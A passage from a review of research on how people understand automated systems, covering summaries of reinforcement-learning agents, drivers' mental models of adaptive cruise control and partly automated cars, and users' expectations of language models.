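| C: low battery, slightly weaker headwind | 12 | 70 | 14 | 58 |
| D: full battery, calm air, ridge ahead in mist | 15 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

The basic algorithm adds A and B to the summary, replaces A with C, and rejects D because 45 is less than 58. The operator sees the aircraft turn back in a headwind twice. The variant also starts with A and B, but it compares C with B, the most similar state, and rejects C because 58 is less than 60. It then compares D with A and replaces A with D. With the variant, the operator sees one decision about wind and one about a ridge.

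### Judging which agent plays better

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty online workers saw clips of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each right choice. Each worker judged all three pairs of agents with three kinds of clips: those chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, those chosen at random, and those from the start of play.

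People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with opening clips (odds ratio 12.1) or random clips (2.4). An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to about 70. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant. When Amir and Amir analysed each pair of agents separately, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Opening clips misled people about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took risks early and viewers expected it to die first.

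In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse clips helped participants choose between the hardest pair of agents (odds ratio 4.2 against basic HIGHLIGHTS) but made no significant difference for the other pairs. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent or the stronger one eat ghosts. A single memorable event may therefore have settled the choice, even though good agents also get caught. Everyone also seems to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent, so the result depends on a handful of videos.

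People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people most on one pair of agents, but it made them no more confident about that pair than random clips did. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Being able to pick the better of two agents is useful to someone buying or deploying one. But participants never had to predict what either agent would do next, so the experiments do not show that they could have supervised one.

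### Critical states and the decision to take over

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea to help people decide when to take control. Its measure is the value of the best action minus the average value of all the actions, and a state is critical if this difference exceeds a threshold. In the table above, the misty ridge has an importance of 45 under HIGHLIGHTS but only 15 under this measure, because two of the three actions are good. The measure therefore favours states in which most actions are bad over those with a single disastrous one.

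Another definition needs no value estimates and treats a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly when its choice makes little difference. If the agent always took its single best action, every state would look critical. There is still no standard definition, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that definitions varied across the eight works it identified.

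Huang and colleagues argue that a person who has seen the policy's critical states knows when to intervene. If she thinks a situation is not critical, she has no reason to care what the agent does. If she and the policy both treat it as critical, she has already seen and approved the agent's action in such a case. She should take over when she considers a situation critical but saw nothing like it among those states.

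Someone who judges a policy by its behaviour in a set of critical states has to notice which kinds of state are missing. The researchers tested this with the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They put together sets of critical states, each with at most one error. The 72 participants either saw one of these sets or were told only that the policy won 95 per cent of games. Seeing the paddle make a wrong move sharply lowered people's trust, but leaving out a whole type of critical state, such as balls arriving from above, did not significantly lower it. People who saw flawless behaviour were too cautious, and almost half of them took control in a critical situation that the paddle would have handled correctly.

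In the main study, 60 people judged two driving policies, one of which had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. One group saw ten critical states per policy. To avoid repetition, the software had sorted the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded moments into ten clusters and taken the top state from each. The other groups saw a one-minute drive or randomly chosen moments. Only the group that saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

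The comparison pools seven critical situations, so it does not show that people took over in the ones the weaker policy handled badly. They were also less willing than the other groups to take over from either policy. This reluctance is useful if the car can handle the situation, but dangerous otherwise.

### Examples chosen for what the viewer will infer

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both use the agent's values or policy to choose examples, and do not consider what a viewer will conclude from them. An earlier project, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, started from the viewer. It assumed that people watch a car to work out its goals, which the software represents as a set of weights θ on features such as distance from other cars. After seeing drives ξ₁ to ξₙ, the viewer's belief in each possible set of weights is

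P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The software repeatedly adds the example that most increases the viewer's belief in the true weights. Suppose the viewer thinks a car is equally likely to be pushy or cautious. Both kinds drive alike on an empty road, so watching the car there leaves her belief that it is pushy at 50 per cent. Then the car cuts in front of another. If a pushy car would do this nine times in ten and a cautious one once in ten, her belief rises to 90 per cent.

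A perfect reasoner would need only one example, because every wrong set of weights would produce a path at least slightly different from the one shown. People cannot see such small differences, so the researchers tried five models of an imprecise viewer. In the best one, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if its path would be far enough from the one shown.

The researchers asked participants to predict which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations, and 161 people remained after inattentive participants were excluded. People shown examples based on the best model scored higher than those shown the single example for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). However, the researchers picked that model after seeing how all five had done, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Scores with the same examples were not significantly better than with a sequence of random encounters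 (p = 0.23).

The number of examples a group saw had almost no relation to its score (r = 0.03). It mattered much more whether the examples covered the car's different strategies. People who saw it merge in front of other cars but never behind them tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on the case they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither. When the researchers required at least one example of each strategy, the model's examples did narrowly beat random encounters (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

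The right model of a viewer may also depend on the task. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers people who expect an agent to repeat what it did in similar situations, without inferring its goals. For them, a useful example resembles many situations they have not yet seen.

### Clips of weaknesses as well as strengths

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) aimed to show what an agent does badly as well as what it does well. Their software searches the agent's history for several kinds of moment, which they call interestingness elements.

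| Element | How the software finds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Counts the agent's visits to each state | Typical behaviour, and gaps in experience |
| Certain and uncertain choices | Measures how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the actions | What it has learned well, and where it may need help |
| Maxima and minima | Compares a state's value with the values of the states that can follow it | Successes, and difficult situations |
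| Sequences | Finds a likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

The measure of evenness is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *N*, where *p*ᵢ is the share of visits to a state on which the agent took action *i* and *N* is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always took the same action in that state and 1 if it took every action equally often.

The researchers trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. The first played well. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road and often ran out of moves. The third had received such a large penalty for drowning that it would not jump onto the logs in the river. Seventy-seven people, who thought they were watching human players, each saw six of 11 kinds of summary and judged how good the players were. Most summaries had four clips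 of about five seconds.

The table shows how far people's comparison of the three agents was from the agents' real performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Clips shown | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
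| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of frequent situations helped people judge which agents could reach high levels but misled them about which agents needed help, while clips of infrequent situations did the reverse. People who saw an equal mix of the two did well on both questions. Those who saw one clip of every kind judged poorly and were the least confident, so more variety was not always better. Sequeira and Gervasio report no significance tests for the distances behind these results, and the distance formula can magnify small differences between average ratings, so only the large contrasts deserve much weight.

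No summary gave people a correct picture of the agent that avoided water, partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. Viewers said which parts of the game each agent needed to practise, and the researchers compared their answers with where that agent had died. The water-avoiding agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and a viewer who correctly said that it needed practice there would have been marked wrong.

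### What the clips leave out

The Frogger results support the main objection to summaries like HIGHLIGHTS, that extreme moments can mislead people about ordinary behaviour. Suppose the aircraft fails one landing in 500, and that landing appears in one of five clips. An operator who takes the clips as typical will expect it to fail a fifth of the time. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a summary should convey how likely each situation is. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and a short note on what each clip is meant to show. Both remedies are easy to add, but neither experiment tested them.

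A second problem is that the agent's own estimates determine what counts as important. If training never included power lines, the aircraft might value its three actions near a power line at 70, 69 and 71. The importance is then only 2, so the clip never appears, even though one of those actions would destroy the aircraft. Amir and Amir recognise that a weak agent may not identify the states people care about. In their first experiment, viewers significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent. This could be because the weaker agents estimated values poorly, or because they lacked skills to show.

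Amir and Amir propose pooling the importance estimates of several agents, which would help if at least one of them had learned about power lines. Sequeira and Gervasio count visits instead, which avoids value estimates. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a third approach, which uses formal verification to show the user a state where the policy breaks a requirement. This could expose the mistake near the power line, but somebody would first have to write a requirement about power lines.

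Separate summaries are also a poor way to compare agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their clips look the same. It proposes showing the situations in which the agents disagree. This would suit a user choosing between two drones in COGLE, although a user who saw only disagreements would learn nothing about weaknesses the drones shared.

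Clips show what an agent did but not why, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) added saliency maps to them. People understood the agents better when the clips showed important states instead of random ones, but adding the maps made no significant difference in most cases. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaces the maps with bars that break the agent's reward into its components.

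### Summaries in words

People who watch clips of an agent have to find the patterns in its behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find them instead. The software translates everything an agent observes and does over 50 episodes into plain sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo then writes a summary of the agent's behaviour. According to one summary, an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps, which is information about ordinary behaviour that clips of selected moments cannot convey.

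Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning wrote summaries after watching about two minutes of video per agent. The model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students accepted 82 per cent of the model's points. Both figures count partial matches as half. The model probably invented some statements. For example, no student agreed with its statement that an agent frequently checked for walls.

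In the main experiment, 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. They rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5 per cent found it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. They then had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents. People given text were not significantly more accurate than people given clips on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one (p = 0.0008).

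Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did. But the language model was given only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was a guess, much like a viewer's own. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern the text describes, which would let readers check the claim against the agent's behaviour.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

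A written summary can also focus on failures. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people "behaviour descriptions", which are short statements about how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The AI only gave advice, but a statement such as "often loses moving targets in strong wind" would help the aircraft's operator in the same way. A behaviour description gives people, at the outset, part of the error boundary that Bansal and colleagues' workers had to discover by losing money.

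The study had 225 participants, who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Behaviour descriptions could make people and the AI more accurate together, because people recognised more of the AI's failures and relied on it more when it was more accurate than they were. A warning about one group of cases also implies that people can worry less about the rest.

Somebody still has to find the failures and decide which to describe. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated both steps in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when it would help. A language model describes each group, then revises the description by comparing cases inside the group with cases outside it. People learn the resulting rules during onboarding,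 a training stage before they start work. In experiments on detecting objects in images and answering questions, the researchers found that this could make the human-AI team more accurate.

The algorithm chooses what to teach based partly on what the user already believes. An operator who already keeps the aircraft on the ground in fog gains nothing from a warning about fog, even if fog causes most of its failures. She would gain more from a rule about moving targets if she has been delegating missions that involve them. However, the rules can cover only failures that appear in the data.

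## Drivers and partly automated cars

The owner's manual for a partly automated car describes where the automation fails, but many buyers prefer to learn by trial and error on the road. They may drive for months before they meet one of these failures, and if they then wrongly predict what the car will do, somebody can be killed.

### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) divides driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Most cars on the market with automation are at Level 2, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible for driving (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*,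 2026). At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and control can shift between it and the driver. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first fully certified Level 3 system in 2022.

Automated functions switch on and off during a journey, so the driver has to know which ones are working. She also needs to know what the car can sense, where it fails and whether it will warn her. Some failures come with a takeover request, an alert telling her to take control, but the software can send one only if it detects the problem. If it misses a pedestrian, the car drives on without warning, which researchers call a silent failure. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, say silent failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures with a takeover request.

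Much of the research on drivers' mental models concerns adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, tested drivers in a simulator with an ACC system modelled on the one in a 2019 Toyota RAV4.

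| Situation | What the ACC does | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slow motorcycle | Misses the motorcycle and accelerates to the set speed | Brake until the next lane is clear |
| The car ahead changes lanes and reveals roadworks | Does not react to them | Brake until the next lane is clear |
| The car ahead drifts towards the hard shoulder | Loses track of it and accelerates | Brake until the next lane is clear |
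| A slow lorry is in the next lane on a curve | Mistakes it for the vehicle ahead and slows down | Nothing |

A driver with some structural understanding could work out the last two rows for herself. The system reacts to vehicles directly in front of it, and on a curve the vehicle directly in front may be in another lane.

### Limits that drivers forget

Matthias Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes a simulator experiment that he and Josef Krems published in 2013. They gave 51 people, in three matched groups of 17, different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the problems, and one included problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

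With experience, the other groups' beliefs moved closer to those of the correctly informed group. Problems that people had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This improved the mental models of the group that had been warned about nonexistent problems. But a driver cannot tell from uneventful driving whether a warning was false or the problem is real but rare.

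Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same forgetting on real roads. Fifteen drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Although the manual described real limits, the drivers still tended to forget the ones they did not experience. Someone who reads that ACC can miss motorcycles may therefore be less prepared for that failure after a year without experiencing it than on her first day.

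Most learning happened early and followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. For example, a driver who makes ten mistakes on her first drive and eight on her second would average 6.4 on the fourth and about five on the eighth. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders of the system's limits, which could appear on the car's screen, but neither experiment tested such reminders.

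The simulator experiment also measured how knowledge affected attention. Drivers worked on a visual side task throughout each drive, and Beggiato took slower work as a sign that they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task when a situation arose that the ACC might not handle. Those who had read the idealised description did so only after experiencing the problem once.

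Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers. It also rose in the group given false warnings, from a lower starting point. Trust fell throughout in the group given the idealised description. A manufacturer that conceals a car's limits may therefore gain trust only until the car first fails.

### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with ACC, 37 of whom completed six tests over six months. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic situations in which owners described what the car would do. Eight questions were about what ACC does and 15 about its limits. Owners also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

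| Average | First test | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what ACC does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers about its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Owners' confidence rose significantly, but their improvement on the questions about limits narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Their initial scores on those questions were only moderately above 40 per cent, the average expected from someone who guessed on the true-or-false statements and got all three situations wrong. Confidence was rated on a different scale, with a minimum of 25 per cent, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not measure overconfidence.

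After six months, 12 of the 37 owners had weak knowledge and high confidence. They answered 67 per cent of all questions correctly and had a confidence score of 90 per cent. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 points since the start, while their test scores had fallen by 3.6. The fall may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used the final test to group the owners, so anyone who happened to do badly on it was more likely to be put in a weak group. Owners also had different makes of ACC, so an answer that was wrong about a typical system could have been right about their own.

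Among the 27 owners who then drove the simulator, test scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered when the ACC missed the motorcycle, the roadworks or the drifting car. Carney and colleagues added drivers from an earlier experiment, whom researchers had screened and trained to have either strong or weak mental models. In the combined data, people with higher scores responded faster in all three situations. This correlation depends heavily on the two trained groups, which may also have differed in other ways because of the screening.

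The strong group, which had received a short but thorough introduction to ACC, scored higher than people who had owned it for six months. They also responded faster to the motorcycle (p = 0.02), but not significantly faster in the other two situations. They probably took the test soon after their training, so some of their advantage might not have lasted.

Knowledge may affect how quickly drivers act more than whether they act. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, drivers with strong and weak mental models were equally likely to switch off adaptive cruise control (ACC) for the roadworks and the drifting car. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced their reactions when ACC failed,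 but their trust in the system did not.

### Names and advertising

Drivers form beliefs about a system before they see its display. In a survey by the American motoring association AAA, 40 per cent of respondents expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* gives the sample as 1,003 US drivers. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) attributes the mistake to the names, but the survey could not show this because it did not ask other drivers about the same systems under neutral names.

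*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) came closer to such a comparison. According to AAA, ninety people drove the same car. Half were told its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that put more emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility.

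Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more confident in the system and more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when it unexpectedly disengaged (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in that time. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. The experiment shows that a short, one-sided introduction can affect how drivers respond to a failure, but it cannot show how much the name contributed, because the groups' training also differed.

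Official criticism of names and advertising has focused on Tesla. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the company's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive, according to a CNBC report cited in a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office. Newsday reported in March 2026 that experts and regulators had called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, because drivers must always watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has since changed the name to Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

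### What regulators found

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has dealt separately with drivers who misuse Tesla's software and with software that fails to warn them. The remedy for recall 23V838, titled "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", was a software update. By late January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99 per cent, had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

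According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the updated software can eventually suspend automatic steering if a driver repeatedly fails to show that she is taking responsibility for the driving. This can discourage inattention, but it does not teach drivers where the system fails. A high completion rate also does not show whether the remedy works. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, EA22002, and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out.

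NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies only on cameras. Glare, fog or dust can blind them, so Tesla added software to detect when their view deteriorates. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

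NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA has to complete it before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026).

A better manual would solve only part of this problem. A driver can learn that glare affects cameras, but she may not be able to judge from her seat how badly it is affecting them now. The interface has to show her this early enough for her to act.

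### Telling the driver how or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should tell its driver just before it acts. Sixty-four students drove a simulator that braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, three groups each heard a different spoken message, and a fourth group heard nothing.

| Group | Message |
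|---|---|
| How | "Car is braking" |
| Why | "Obstacle ahead" |
| How and why | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |
| No message | None |

The "how" message describes the action, not how the system works. Students who heard only that message drove off the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both "how" and "why". Adding "why" made no difference for students who did not hear the "how" message. Students accepted the system more when they heard a reason, but the combined message, which was the safest, produced the most negative feelings.

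Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, but the study did not measure this feeling. They compared six measures of safe driving and found a significant effect on only one. The reported F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons (0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008).

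The car in this experiment always braked for a good reason, and participants did not have to predict what it would do. The results therefore concern how people drive with a system that works, and do not show whether the messages would help when it fails. Koo's later dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, adds two experiments with visual messages in a real car on public roads. Drivers again wanted advance information, but too much overwhelmed them.

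The timing of an explanation seems to affect trust. Lionel Robert's group at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness. An explanation given afterward might still help a driver predict what the car will do next time.

### What a display can show when the car has missed something

Some in-car displays show the objects the car has detected, the path it plans to take, or both. These displays can reveal a failure that triggers no warning, if the driver notices that something is missing. For example, if the display draws a coloured box around every vehicle but not around the pedestrian ahead, the car may not have detected the pedestrian.

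Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that could overlay information on the road view. Four equal groups saw boxes around detected objects, a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds, both, or neither. Each driver experienced six silent failures. For those with an overlay, the display then omitted the box around the hazard, showed a path running into it, or did both, depending on their group.

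After each failure, drivers rated their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next. Drivers who saw only boxes rated it higher than those who had no display and those who saw both boxes and path. The path displays instead raised trust, by 16 points when shown alone and 21 points when shown with boxes; the average trust rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to react to a hazard, so higher trust is a doubtful benefit.

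Drivers took over successfully in 186 of 218 recorded events. Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the displays on success, but they conclude that the displays helped indirectly by improving situation awareness.

| Display | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Boxes and path | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

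The figures are on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no difference from driving without a display. The path alone increased trust but apparently did not improve takeovers overall. Boxes look more promising, but the estimates are very uncertain, with 12 drivers per display.

The indirect effect may be partly an artifact of timing, because drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. A driver who had just failed to avoid a pedestrian would probably rate her awareness lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. A prediction test just before each hazard would avoid this problem, provided that the car handled some of the hazards correctly. Wang and colleagues also report lower awareness at night in their results, but in their discussion they say it was higher and attribute this to greater vigilance.

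### Knowing the limits and watching the road

A display helps only if the driver looks at both it and the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites studies in which drivers of automated cars reported about half the workload of manual driving and looked less at the centre of the road. Some drivers of Level 2 cars take up other tasks, as though they had a Level 3 system. As automation becomes more reliable, the person overseeing it becomes less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over. A driver who knows every limit in the manual can therefore still miss a motorcycle because she is reading a message.

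A driver may also see a hazard but expect the car to deal with it. Carney and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Victor and others whose title describes drivers making an incorrect prediction "despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel".

| Driver | When the slow motorcycle appears | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the road and knows the limit | She brakes at once | Nothing more |
| Watches the road but does not know the limit | She waits for the car to brake, then brakes late | Training or a reminder about motorcycles |
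| Knows the limit but is not watching | She does not see the motorcycle in time | A system that detects inattention and alerts her |
| Neither watches nor knows | She looks up late and still expects the car to brake | Both |

Researchers can tell the middle two apart only if they record where the driver was looking and what she expected the car to do, as well as whether she braked in time.

Beggiato's side task showed that understanding can guide attention, because a driver who knows where ACC fails can look up before she gets there. But his participants met problems within three drives, and Wang and colleagues' participants met six failures in one session, after a practice failure from which they learned what to expect. An owner whose car has worked for months without incident has far less reason to keep looking. Longer studies would have to record both her knowledge and her gaze, and either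 wait for failures that may never happen or stage them safely in a simulator after months of ordinary driving.

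## What people expect of language models, and how far behaviour can be predicted

A driver has to learn the limits of a system that does one job, but a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, will attempt almost any job described in words. Nobody can list all the jobs it does badly, so users have to guess from the few answers they have seen, and they tend to guess as they would about a person. Somebody who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because people learn arithmetic first. A user who sees a model solve the physics problems therefore expects it to manage the arithmetic too, but the model may still get the arithmetic wrong.

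### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this habit, which they call the human generalisation function. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model, so participants' opinions of particular products could not affect their answers. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections for language models, and ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles chosen because models found them hard. The researchers collected 18,972 responses.

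Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is weak evidence of ability in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. On 492 pairs held out for testing, BERT distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern, in which wrong answers are more likely to change beliefs than right ones. BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

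Some of the inferences were mistaken, as when people saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answer one question correctly and became more confident about another that it then got wrong. It correctly calculated an economic quantity called the marginal propensity to consume but got a short sum of single-digit numbers wrong. It solved a puzzle about three football players swapping positions, then failed an almost identical one. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

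These particular mistakes belong to an old model, but the problem can affect any model with uneven abilities. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which the more able of two models serves its user worse. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who understands A's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She sees B solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds. If she asks equal numbers of each, B gets a third of them wrong. The performance she experiences is

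Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*)

where *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of her questions that are *x* when she uses model *f*. A benchmark asks every model the same questions, so it cannot detect this effect.

### When a mistake is expensive

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. For a question on which a person's belief in the model is *b*, the score is

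*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. A user with a given α should rely on the model when *b* is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent and α = 99 to one of 99 per cent. The researchers rescaled the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

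| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become falsely confident in larger models and so use them where they fail.

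The evidence for that reversal is slight. At the 99 per cent threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and the estimates rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Wrong answers dominate the score at that threshold, so it is roughly one minus the average belief on questions the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that, on average, people gave every model a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on the questions it failed. That is a serious misjudgement, but a user who demanded 99 per cent certainty would not rely on a model she thought had a 60 per cent chance of being right. The experiment is better evidence that people predicted every model's mistakes poorly than that they would use the best model most recklessly.

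Participants had also seen only one answer, while somebody who uses a model every day sees hundreds. Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as they learn what models can do, and recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Beliefs about assistants

Users also have beliefs about what kind of thing a language model is. Rismani and colleagues cite research by Mehmood and others in which some people saw language models as helpful tools and others as suspicious actors. They also cite the word-game study by Gero and colleagues, which divided a player's mental model into the AI's overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and how it produces a single output. The survey by Vafa and colleagues mostly concerns knowledge of topics. If an assistant can act as well as answer, users also need to know what it can open, change or send.

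In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman and colleagues studied what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, one that can carry out tasks. Sanchez and colleagues group this study with others that rely on interviews and open written questions. These methods reveal the beliefs people think to mention, but may miss a false belief that seems too obvious to state.

Sanchez and colleagues' example, the belief that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, could be one of these. They do not estimate how many users hold it, but it is easy to see how someone would acquire it. The .gitignore file lists files for Git, the version-control program, to ignore. The agent is a separate program that can open any file its permissions allow. When the agent saves its work through Git, Git leaves out the listed files, as the user expected, so watching the agent work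 may strengthen her belief. She could correct it by reading a log of every file the agent opened.

Correcting users' beliefs about a system may not make them better at overseeing it. In the writing-assistant experiment described earlier, people who learned how the assistant works had more errors in their letters, although Rismani and colleagues had predicted fewer. In their eight-person pilot, errors appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, compared with 22 per cent of those accepted by people who knew only how to use it.

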